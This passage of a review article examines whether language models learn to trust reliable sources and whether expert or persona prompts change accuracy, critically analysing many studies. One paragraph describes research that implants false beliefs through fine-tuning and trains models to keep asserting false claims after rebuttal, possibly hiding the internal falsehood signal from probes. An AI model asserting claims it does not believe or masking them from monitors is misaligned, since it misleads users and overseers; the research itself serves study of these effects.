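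Nobody told the models what the token meant, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can work out for themselves which web domains are rich in knowledge. But their junk text had the same format as the useful text, and it wasted storage only because its facts rarely recurred, not because they were false. Junk that repeated the biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. By this standard, a website that posted the same myth a hundred times would count as useful. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn more from some sources than others, but it has no bearing on whether they believe those sources more.

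In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used real web pages rather than invented biographies. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. Average scores improved at all four model sizes they tested (600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters). The 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

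The gain was 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 3.3 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.2 on MMLU, and scores fell on three of the other tests. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the individual figures are less reliable than the average.

Learning which sites to trust is probably not the main reason the model does better. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the model didn't need recognisable site names. It might still have learned which random strings marked good pages, as the models of Allen-Zhu and Li had apparently done with their token. But short topic labels such as "technology leader biography", which carry little information about reliability, worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model either gives priority to useful sources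 or simply organises the web better in its representations, with no notion of quality, but they don't decide between the two.

Two follow-ups make the second explanation more likely. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion, which supports the main finding. But labels for a page's educational quality did not speed up training, nor did labels for its topic and format. If the gain came from learning what to trust, quality labels should have helped most. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores do help when they are fine-grained, while coarse labels of any kind make no noticeable difference. Adding a fine-grained quality score to the address gave an early advantage that faded as training went on. How fine-grained a label is seems to matter more than whether it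 describes quality.

### Believing a source more

Testing whether a model believes a source requires claims that can be right or wrong, and questions that don't mention the source. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had one description from "TechNews" and a conflicting one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The paper then tested which outlet's description the model would recall for the remaining 20.

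The model's answers matched TechNews 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 100% when the descriptions agreed 90% of the time, and 92% when they agreed 75% of the time. When the outlets were equally reliable, the answers matched TechNews 60% of the time instead of the expected 50%, which gives some idea of the noise.

The model therefore generalized from TechNews's record to chatbots for which it had no independent evidence. However, it may only have learned that unsourced descriptions match TechNews's, since recalling a description is much like predicting one in the training text. Berglund and colleagues also tried to make the model behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, but their early results were inconclusive.

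Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, required the model to use what a source had stated. They gave Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, facts about 4,000 famous people under made-up aliases. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, xyz is the alias for Cleopatra and qwerty is a random tag that stands for the source. Separate training examples ask about the alias (what did xyz do?) and give the answer (queen).

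The training had two stages. In the first, definitions under one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions under another tag never did. In the second, the model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, without questions or answers. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, treating all the new definitions as correct.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small on questions about a person's life and larger on direct questions about whom the alias stood for, and it persisted over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The model had become equally good at predicting the text of both kinds of definition, so it hadn't learned one set of sentences better than the other. But it made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag when answering questions, which is close to what people mean by believing a source.

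In a version of the experiment where the tags were right about reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions tagged as reliable than on true ones tagged as unreliable. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in other models, including LLaMA-2-7B.

Some results are harder to explain as trust. When the second stage included a third tag that the model had never seen, the model identified the people behind aliases with that tag better than those behind aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they merged the two training stages. Also, when the question was whom an alias stood for, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition.

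A linear probe on the model's activations during a question couldn't detect which tag the alias's definition had carried. So the tag seems to have its effect earlier, during training, and the model probably doesn't recall the source and then decide whether to accept the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a training step on a definition tends to move the model's parameters in a direction closer to that of a step on the matching questions and answers when the definition looks reliable. They don't know why. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains their result and that of Berglund and colleagues as an inference about how reliable each source is. Given the failed probe, any such inference probably happens while the model is learning the definition.

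An explicit warning works worse than a random tag. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on false documents that opened with a clear disclaimer. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false, but training on them still made the models treat the content as true. The disclaimer weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. Replacing the disclaimer with an instruction to pretend that the information was true stopped training from implanting the belief.

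The difference may arise because the model had evidence that the random tag was unreliable. In the main experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, statements with that tag were wrong about 1,000 people, and the model had seen the right answers. When a disclaimer is attached to a document about an invented event, the model has no such answers to compare with the document. The instruction to pretend may succeed because it presents the falsehood as part of a performance, so the model learns to imitate a believer without changing its answers elsewhere.

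A model may firmly assert a claim without believing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept whatever appears in a marked section of the prompt. After two rebuttals, the trained models still maintained a false claim in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. In the original model, an internal signal measured 0.53 for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. After training, it was about 0.01 for both. The model may no longer treat the false claims as false, but the paper acknowledges that training may instead have changed the model's representations so that the measuring tool no longer picks up the signal.

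### Imitating a source when its label appears

The clearest test of imitation uses one trained model and changes only the label in the prompt. Gao and colleagues did this with their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Before each question, they put the web address of either 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table gives the model's accuracy on four tests of science and common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt.

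| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On average, Fact Monster's web address raised accuracy by about 3.5 points and 4chan's lowered it by 1.7. The model's stored knowledge stayed the same, so the address changed only how the model used it. But a trivia site differs from a message board in format as well as accuracy. Its pages are full of questions with short, correct answers, and an address associated with this format would help on a quiz even if the model had learned nothing about reliability. A fairer test would compare Fact Monster with a quiz site that is often wrong.

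Adding a web address to the prompt hardly changed the accuracy of a standard model, which had not seen addresses placed before its training documents. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each of their ten tests, such as a fact-quiz site for elementary science, and included five worked examples in the prompt. With the address, the standard model's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, and that of a model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Wikipedia's address made the standard model's free-form writing less toxic, but the reduction was smaller than for the model trained with addresses. A standard model can apparently pick up some of a source's manner from its address without answering more questions correctly, which is a reason not to expect much from telling it that it is an expert.

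In the mixture formula, a label replaces the model's estimate of who is writing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) points out that without a label, a few Reddit-like sentences can shift a model into writing like Reddit.

But a model trained with labels may get worse at estimating the source without them. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average fell to 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for the standard model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar drawback in artificial languages with a hidden source. Models trained with labels did better on long prompts, which contain enough text to identify the source, but worse on short ones, and questions to chatbots are typically short and unlabeled.

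Some questions have different correct answers in different countries, so imitating the right source doesn't always mean choosing truth over error. *MAPLE* (2026) studied such questions and found that keeping web addresses in news text during training gave a modest but consistent benefit. The address probably helps because it identifies the outlet and often the country. Some developers already label their training data on a large scale. Each training text for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, began with its content type, language, domain and source. The developers' stated reason was to speed up learning, not to teach the model which sources to trust.

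### When nothing marks the source

Most training text isn't labeled for reliability, so a model could favor good sources only by recognizing them from features such as style and spelling. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this. They invented 1,000 people and two conflicting sets of facts about each, then presented one set in five newspaper-style texts and the other in five novel-style texts. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on both, they compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of the competing facts.

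The model favored the newspaper version in 63.9% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. It favored newspapers over social media in 60.7% of cases and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%, but showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Phrasing the test statements like a novel didn't make the model favor the novel's version more often, so it wasn't just matching styles. Three other models of about the same size, two of them Chinese models that Li and colleagues tested in Chinese, also favored newspapers and correct spelling. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

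Even when the texts didn't conflict, the model learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles and ended up more accurate on them. So it may have favored the newspaper version partly because it had learned that version better, and not only because it trusted the style more.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that models favor features of text that usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test it, they attributed facts to invented newspapers and varied how often neutral texts supported each group of papers. With equal support, the model showed almost no preference. As support for one group grew, the model increasingly favored that group's claims about people for whom it had no other evidence. When they applied the same method to style, equal support for newspapers and novels removed the original preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels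 reversed it. Ease of learning can't explain the reversal, because the writing styles hadn't changed.

Like Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented arithmetic, this one doesn't separate truth from agreement with the majority. If most of the web repeats a misconception, this mechanism would also increase a model's trust in sources that repeat it. The experiment also doesn't show how the original preference arose, because Li and colleagues changed the data only during fine-tuning. They lacked the computing power to do the same during initial training.

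Larger models may learn to ignore gibberish without getting better at discounting fluent but worthless posts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that adding large amounts of random or word-shuffled text harmed a model with 15 million parameters, but that the performance gap closed as models grew. Such text is easy to tell from prose. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) used real Twitter/X posts, whose vocabulary was as rich as that of the comparison text, and found that more junk did more damage in all four models it tested.

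Trained models favour some of the sources named in a prompt over others. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found systematic preferences among sources, which also depended on how the prompt framed them. The Learn2Discern benchmark attributes altered answers to real news sites with known reliability ratings. It distinguishes models that misjudge a site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but don't use that judgement in their answers.

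## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more accurate?

Many guides to chatbots recommend opening a request with an expert role, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer." Companies also put roles in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message. The first studies reported large benefits, but a benefit could mean that people preferred the answers, that the model reasoned more carefully, or that it had better access to information it had learned.

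### Answers that a judge prefers

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 three examples and had it write a paragraph describing the ideal expert to answer each request. The model then answered the request with that paragraph in its prompt. For a question about the structure of an atom, the paragraph described a physicist specialising in atomic structure. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with GPT-3.5's ordinary ones. It rated the expert version better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version better 23% of the time.

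Xu and colleagues did not check the answers for accuracy. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108, and models used as judges tend to reward length. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) encountered this problem in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* when Mistral-7B, a small open model, graded its own answers. It preferred the version written with a mathematician role in 68 out of 100 comparisons. On a separate set of maths questions graded by a larger model, the same role lowered Mistral's score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10.

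The descriptions in *ExpertPrompting* also contained more than an identity. The physicist's description mentioned protons and neutrons in a nucleus, electrons in shells, and the strong nuclear force, which is close to an outline of a good answer. Unlike the ordinary answer, the expert answer covered the strong nuclear force. When *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) applied the method to reasoning tests with known answers, the average gain was 1% and not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

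### A role that prompts reasoning

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) measured accuracy on 12 tests of arithmetic, common sense and simple puzzles. Its arithmetic prompt told GPT-3.5 that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. The prompt also included a reply accepting the role, which the researchers had picked from several that the model generated. Accuracy rose on ten of the tests and barely changed on the other two, where GPT-3.5 was already right at least 97% of the time.

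Most of the improvement came from three puzzles: joining the last letters of several words, working out whether a coin is heads up after some flips, and keeping track of objects that people swap. With a role, GPT-3.5 went through the steps of these puzzles instead of answering with little or no working, and its accuracy rose by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 3 points on the other nine tests. The role didn't need to involve expertise, since the one used for the coin puzzle was the coin itself.

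The researchers concluded that role-play works as an indirect request to reason step by step. A direct request, "Let's think step by step," did even better on the coin and object puzzles but worse on the last-letter puzzles. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps without being asked, should gain less from either role-play or the direct request.

To see whether the choice of role mattered, the researchers tried eight roles on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each, and SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems.

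| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Maths beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The farmer role scored within half a point of the mathematician role on both tests, so mathematical expertise can't explain much of the mathematician role's advantage over no role. But the two incompetent roles lowered accuracy, just as a conspiracy theorist's answers in the prompt had made GPT-3 less truthful.

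Wording mattered about as much as the choice of role. On AQuA, accuracy was 57.1% when the prompt only stated that the model was a maths teacher, and 63.8% with the full version. Of that difference, 2.4 points came from one cheerful sentence at the end of the model's reply, which invited the student to explore the wonders of mathematics. The researchers compared these versions on AQuA itself, so the best figure probably overstates how accurate the model would be on new problems.

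### 162 roles on the same questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles, enough to make a lucky choice of role less of a concern. Of these, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend. Each model answered 2,410 MMLU questions, balanced across 26 subjects. Each role appeared in four wordings: "You are a lawyer," "You are talking to a lawyer," and a version of each that began with "Imagine." This came to about 1.56 million prompts per model.

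Zheng and colleagues tested nine open instruction-tuned models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used six in the main tests and the other three, all from the Qwen2.5 family, to help check whether larger models are more sensitive to roles. They found no such trend.

A regression estimated the effect of each role while allowing for differences in the models' overall accuracy. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did for Mistral. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller Llama-3 model, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B showed no significant response to any of the 162 roles. These results make a large general benefit very unlikely for such models on multiple-choice questions, although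 the study could have missed a gain of a fraction of a point.

Answers were slightly more accurate when the assigned role matched the subject of the question than when it didn't. The regression coefficient was 0.004 (p < 0.01), or 0.4 percentage points, which is about 10 questions out of 2,410. This compares one role with another, such as a lawyer with a doctor on questions about law, so it gives no reason to prefer a matching role to no role. If an assigned role strongly changed the model's estimate of who is writing, the benefit should be greatest in the expert's own field. An effect this small suggests that the role hardly changes whose knowledge the answer draws on.

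"You are talking to a lawyer" also worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer." The first wording describes the user and the second assigns a role to the model, but the experiment doesn't show why the first did better. Other differences were similarly small and have no obvious connection with expertise. For example, roles based on work and school relationships did better than occupations.

Zheng and colleagues then tested three properties of the prompt as possible predictors of its effect: how common the role's name is, how closely the prompt resembles the question, and how predictable the text is to the model. None of these explained much. The resemblance between prompt and question had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, but −0.02 in Qwen2.5-72B.

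### Picking the best role for each question

Roles look much more useful with hindsight. Zheng and colleagues also calculated how accurate each model would be if it always used the best of the 162 roles for the question at hand, and this raised accuracy significantly. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a good choice of role could achieve. However, 162 attempts at a question leave a lot of room for luck. If each role independently has a 5% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

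1 − 0.95^162 ≈ 99.98%

Even with a 1% chance per role, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a role, and each of 162 roles has an independent 5% chance of changing any answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A typical role then gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%. Choosing the best role for each question after marking the answers gives nearly 100%, and choosing the worst gives nearly 0%, even though no role carries any information about the subject. Real roles aren't independent, since a model gives the same answer to many questions whatever its role, so choosing the best real role for each question gives a lower accuracy. That accuracy still reflects chance as well as any real benefit from the roles. A useful control would be to ask each question with 162 meaningless variations of the prompt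 and take the best result for each question.

If some roles really improve accuracy, it should also be possible to predict which role will help with a given question. Zheng and colleagues developed methods for choosing a role using 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. One method chose the role whose prompt most resembled the question. Another used a classifier to identify the question's field, with 78.1% accuracy, and then chose the role from that field that had done best on the training questions. A third trained a classifier to predict good roles directly. Most methods did only marginally better than choosing at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The second method's failure is the most informative because it usually identified the right field, but a role's good record in that field still didn't carry over to new questions.

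Selection could also account for some of the large gains in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, and reported improvements of up to 44 percentage points. To save money, they tried all eight roles on GPT-4o-mini, then gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the role that did best on the same benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% on AQuA with a plain prompt and 82.7% with the role chosen this way. With a role it had proposed from a description of the task, it scored 68.5%, about the same as the 67.7% it scored with the step-by-step instruction alone.

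The 44-point gain is even less likely to come from expertise. Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, scored 20.9% on AQuA with a plain prompt, 23.2% with the step-by-step instruction, and 67.3% when the prompt included a role. Random guessing would score 20%. Without any role, the model solved more than 85% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, so it can evidently do arithmetic.

A more plausible cause is the way Khan and colleagues extracted the answers. Their program took the first text in the response that fit the required format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may have recorded A when a response discussed option A before choosing D. The role could therefore have changed the layout of Gemma's responses without changing its conclusions. On GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, the five GPT models scored between 1.4 points lower and 0.3 points higher with the selected role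 than with a plain prompt.

### Lower scores with an expert role

Hu and colleagues report that expert roles reduce accuracy. They wrote each of their 12 roles in three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. In one comparison, accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version and to 66.3% with the longest. They don't name the model used, but the 71.6% baseline is close only to that of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 71.7% in their main results.

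Those main results cover five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them, labelled R1 below, are versions of Llama and Qwen trained further on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each model's MMLU accuracy with its default system prompt, with an empty one, and with an expert role chosen for the subject area, as well as its average accuracy across all 12 roles. Mistral has no default system prompt, so it has no separate result for an empty one.

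| Model | Default | Empty | Matched expert | Average role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | – | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Every model did worse with the matched expert role than with its default system prompt, but part of the loss comes from removing the default prompt, which the role replaces. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing that prompt without adding a role lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

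Hu and colleagues used expert prompts in only two of the four subject areas. The prompt described a science and engineering expert for the sciences and a humanities scholar for the humanities, but a "helpful assistant" for the social sciences and the remaining subjects. In the main results, Qwen2.5-7B scored the same with and without the expert prompt in the sciences (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%), so its entire loss came from the two areas with the "helpful assistant" prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues report losses in all four areas, which is hard to reconcile with these figures if both describe the same model.

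Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell with genuine expert roles, from 58.9% to 45.1% in the sciences and from 65.1% to 50.6% in the humanities. But in the social sciences it scored 21.8% with the helpful-assistant prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing. Trouble recalling facts should not push accuracy below chance. The prompt may instead have made Llama favor a particular letter regardless of the question. Hu and colleagues counted as the answer whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as the next token, so a preference for one letter would look like lost knowledge.

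Choosing the right expert made no consistent difference either. Two models were more accurate with the matched expert than with the average role, one was equally accurate and two were less accurate. If roles do harm accuracy on this test, the harm seems to depend little on which role the model receives.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role may put the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, though none of their experiments tests this directly. The explanation fits their findings that longer role descriptions reduced accuracy more and that the models most heavily trained to obey system prompts lost the most accuracy. But a long passage of irrelevant text before a question might have the same effect. Testing the models with neutral text of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

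Results were more mixed for open-ended requests. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and had Qwen3-32B score the responses from 1 to 10. In the comparison that produced the 71.6% baseline, long expert roles raised scores in five categories, including writing, reasoning and extracting information from text. They lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in maths. Each category has only ten requests, so the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

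Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories, including writing. One maths question asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, Mistral correctly answered 35/36, because only a pair of ones gives a lower total. With the mathematician role, it wrongly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on to reproduce the better answers that roles had produced, and a switch that activates it only for suitable requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

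### Roles that users assign

People who give a chatbot a role often want a document, a plan or some advice, which has no single correct answer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took such requests from logs of real conversations and made two versions of each, one with the user's role and one without. They added the same constraints to both, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. A model playing the user continued each conversation for up to five turns. A language model judged the responses against a checklist written for each task without reference to the role, and a program checked whether they met the constraints.

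This study tested newer models than the studies above, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how much the score changed when the prompt included the role, in percentage points of each measure's maximum. The two other Qwen3.5 models tested gave results similar to the ones shown.

| Model | Expert depth | Domain correctness | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|---|
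| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +6.1 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

In one case, a user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the request included "as a data scientist," the model dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that giving a lot of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. This kind of detail earns points on the depth checklist, but the evaluation didn't include checking the medical advice against any outside source.

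Responses with a role were also longer, as in *ExpertPrompting*. Among pairs of similar length, the gain in depth for the Qwen models was about half as large, though still clear. The extra length also gave the models more room to include specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 such cases from Qwen3.5-397B by hand. About a third were statistics and a quarter were names of institutions or other entities. Nobody looked these details up, so they could be true. After adjusting for length, Ji and colleagues found that the role made no significant difference to how often the Qwen models included unsupported specifics.

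The fall in constraint-following is more certain, because it appeared in all eight models, didn't depend on a judge and persisted after the adjustment for length. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the response, such as required words and length limits, and less for titles and section labels. This could also affect tests of accuracy, because a scoring program may mark correct answers as wrong if a role makes the model less likely to use the required format.

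Domain correctness is the study's closest measure of accuracy, but it is also one of the least reliable. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of responses. Qwen and Gemini judged the responses written with a role slightly more correct, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them less correct. The study had no answer key to check these judgments against, so it can't establish whether roles made these newer models more accurate.

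## Do models match their accuracy to the knowledge of the role they play?

Expert roles barely change how many test questions a model answers correctly. But a prompt can also assign a role that should know less than the model, such as a four-year-old, or a historian answering a chemistry question. If a model answers as the assigned character would, its accuracy should rise and fall with the character's knowledge, and details such as the character's name should make no difference.

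### Children and the wrong experts

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, followed each MMLU question with a phrase such as "If you were a high school computer science expert, which answer would you choose?" They tested ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. On average, the models did best when playing an expert in the subject of the question, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert from another area.

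That is the expected order, but Salewski and colleagues never asked the questions without a role, so the whole difference could come from mismatched expert roles lowering accuracy. They also tested neutral roles such as "person" and "average student", and ChatGPT did as well in these as in the roles of experts in related subjects.

In another test of age roles, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car in about 45 words each, and an image-recognition model matched photographs to the descriptions. The image model picked the right car about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, compared with 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old. The two-year-old's descriptions mostly resembled one another. The low score shows that ChatGPT left out details, which it can do while still having access to them.

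In another task, Vicuna chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs and had to learn which paid more. It earned more on average when playing older roles, up to the age of 20, with no significant change from 20 to 60. Vocabulary can't explain this result, because the model's whole answer was "1" or "2".

### Three requirements for a role

The most systematic test comes from Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, who first set out how roles ought to affect accuracy:

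- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model does with no role. The measure is accuracy with the role minus accuracy without it, which should be zero or more.
- Irrelevant details should not matter. The measure is the same difference for the worst of 12 names ("Your name is Yumi") or the worst of six favourite colours, and it should be zero.
- More relevant knowledge should mean better answers. The measure is the Kendall rank correlation between the expected order of the roles and their order by accuracy, and it should be positive.

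To calculate the Kendall correlation, written τ, take every possible pair of roles. Let C be the number of pairs in which the role that should know more has the higher accuracy, and D the number in which it has the lower accuracy. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 when the order of accuracy perfectly matches the order of education levels and −1 when it is completely reversed. The study's six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, form 15 pairs. If accuracy rose with each level except that the graduate role scored below both the college and high-school roles, 13 pairs would be in the right order and two in the wrong one, so τ would be (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. τ ignores the size of the differences, so a model that gained a tenth of a point per level would get a perfect 1, even though the gains might be noise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore resampled the answers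 10,000 times and counted a correlation only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

The study tested nine open instruction-tuned models, three each from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions from TruthfulQA, a harder version of MMLU, school and competition maths, and a set of reasoning puzzles.

### Experts, names and schooling

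Expert roles met the first requirement in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. A role that makes no significant difference counts as meeting it, so these figures mean that expert roles seldom reduced accuracy significantly. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results. Experts tailored to each question did not make it significantly worse on any task, and one kind of tailored expert improved it on 37% of tasks. With the most narrowly specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

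A language model read each question and wrote the tailored roles for it at three levels of detail. For a question about a collision between two carts, the roles might be an expert in physics, one in classical mechanics and one in elastic collisions. Across all nine models, the two more detailed levels significantly improved accuracy, while the broad level and a single fixed expert for each task did not.

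But "expert in elastic collisions" also gives the model a hint about which part of physics it needs. In a task where the model had to answer from a passage that contradicted well-known facts, the hint could amount to an instruction, because a sample role was an expert in applying the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". Comparing these roles with prompts that name the topic without assigning an identity would show how much of the gain comes from the hint.

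Names and favourite colours had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. The largest drops in accuracy were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of 12 names makes a false positive more likely, much as choosing the best of 162 roles exaggerates their benefit, but chance can't produce a 30-point drop on hundreds of questions. A regression that used all the names and colours also found a significant loss. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

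In 3% to 14% of tasks, a model did better with every one of the names or colours than with no role. Names and favourite colours are irrelevant to skills such as algebra, so adding a sentence probably mattered more than its content. Salewski and colleagues had seen something similar on MMLU, where adding "black", "white", "male" or "female" to an expert role lowered accuracy in both models they tested. In ChatGPT, all four words had about the same effect. Some of the largest losses in the later study could also come from formatting, because a program extracted the answers by searching for set patterns.

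The third requirement had the least consistent results. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the role's level of education, and τ was significantly positive on 51% to 88% of tasks. In the smaller versions and all the Qwen models, education mostly had no significant effect. On most tasks, neither the match between the expert's subject and the question nor the expert's degree of specialisation made a significant difference.

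Across all models and tasks, each step up in education added an average of 0.7 points, or 3.5 points over the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each step in specialisation added 0.8 points. Replacing an expert in an unrelated subject with one in the right subject takes two steps of 0.2 points each, which gives the same 0.4 points that Zheng and colleagues found for matching roles.

A model that ignored its role would meet the first two requirements and fail the third. Whether that is a fault depends on how the model is used. A trainee teacher practising spotting mistakes needs a model that makes them. Someone who assigns the role of a schoolchild to get simple wording probably still wants the right answer.

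Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to meet all three requirements by writing them into the prompt. They also tried having the model answer without a role and then revise its answer in the role. Both methods generally made the smaller models worse. In the two largest, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they reduced the effect of names and colours without worsening the results for expert roles. Revising also weakened the link between accuracy and the role's knowledge, perhaps because the model stayed close to its first answer.

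### Roles that carry a stereotype

You can infer little about what a person knows from their name, but some identities come with a stereotype about it. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 demographic roles to GPT-3.5 and tested it on 24 sets of questions, 22 of them from MMLU. With "a physically-disabled person" or "a Religious person", accuracy was more than 35% lower in relative terms than with "Human" (a fall from 60% to 39% would count as 35%). Accuracy with "Human" did not differ significantly from accuracy with no role. The roles of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person caused no significant overall loss.

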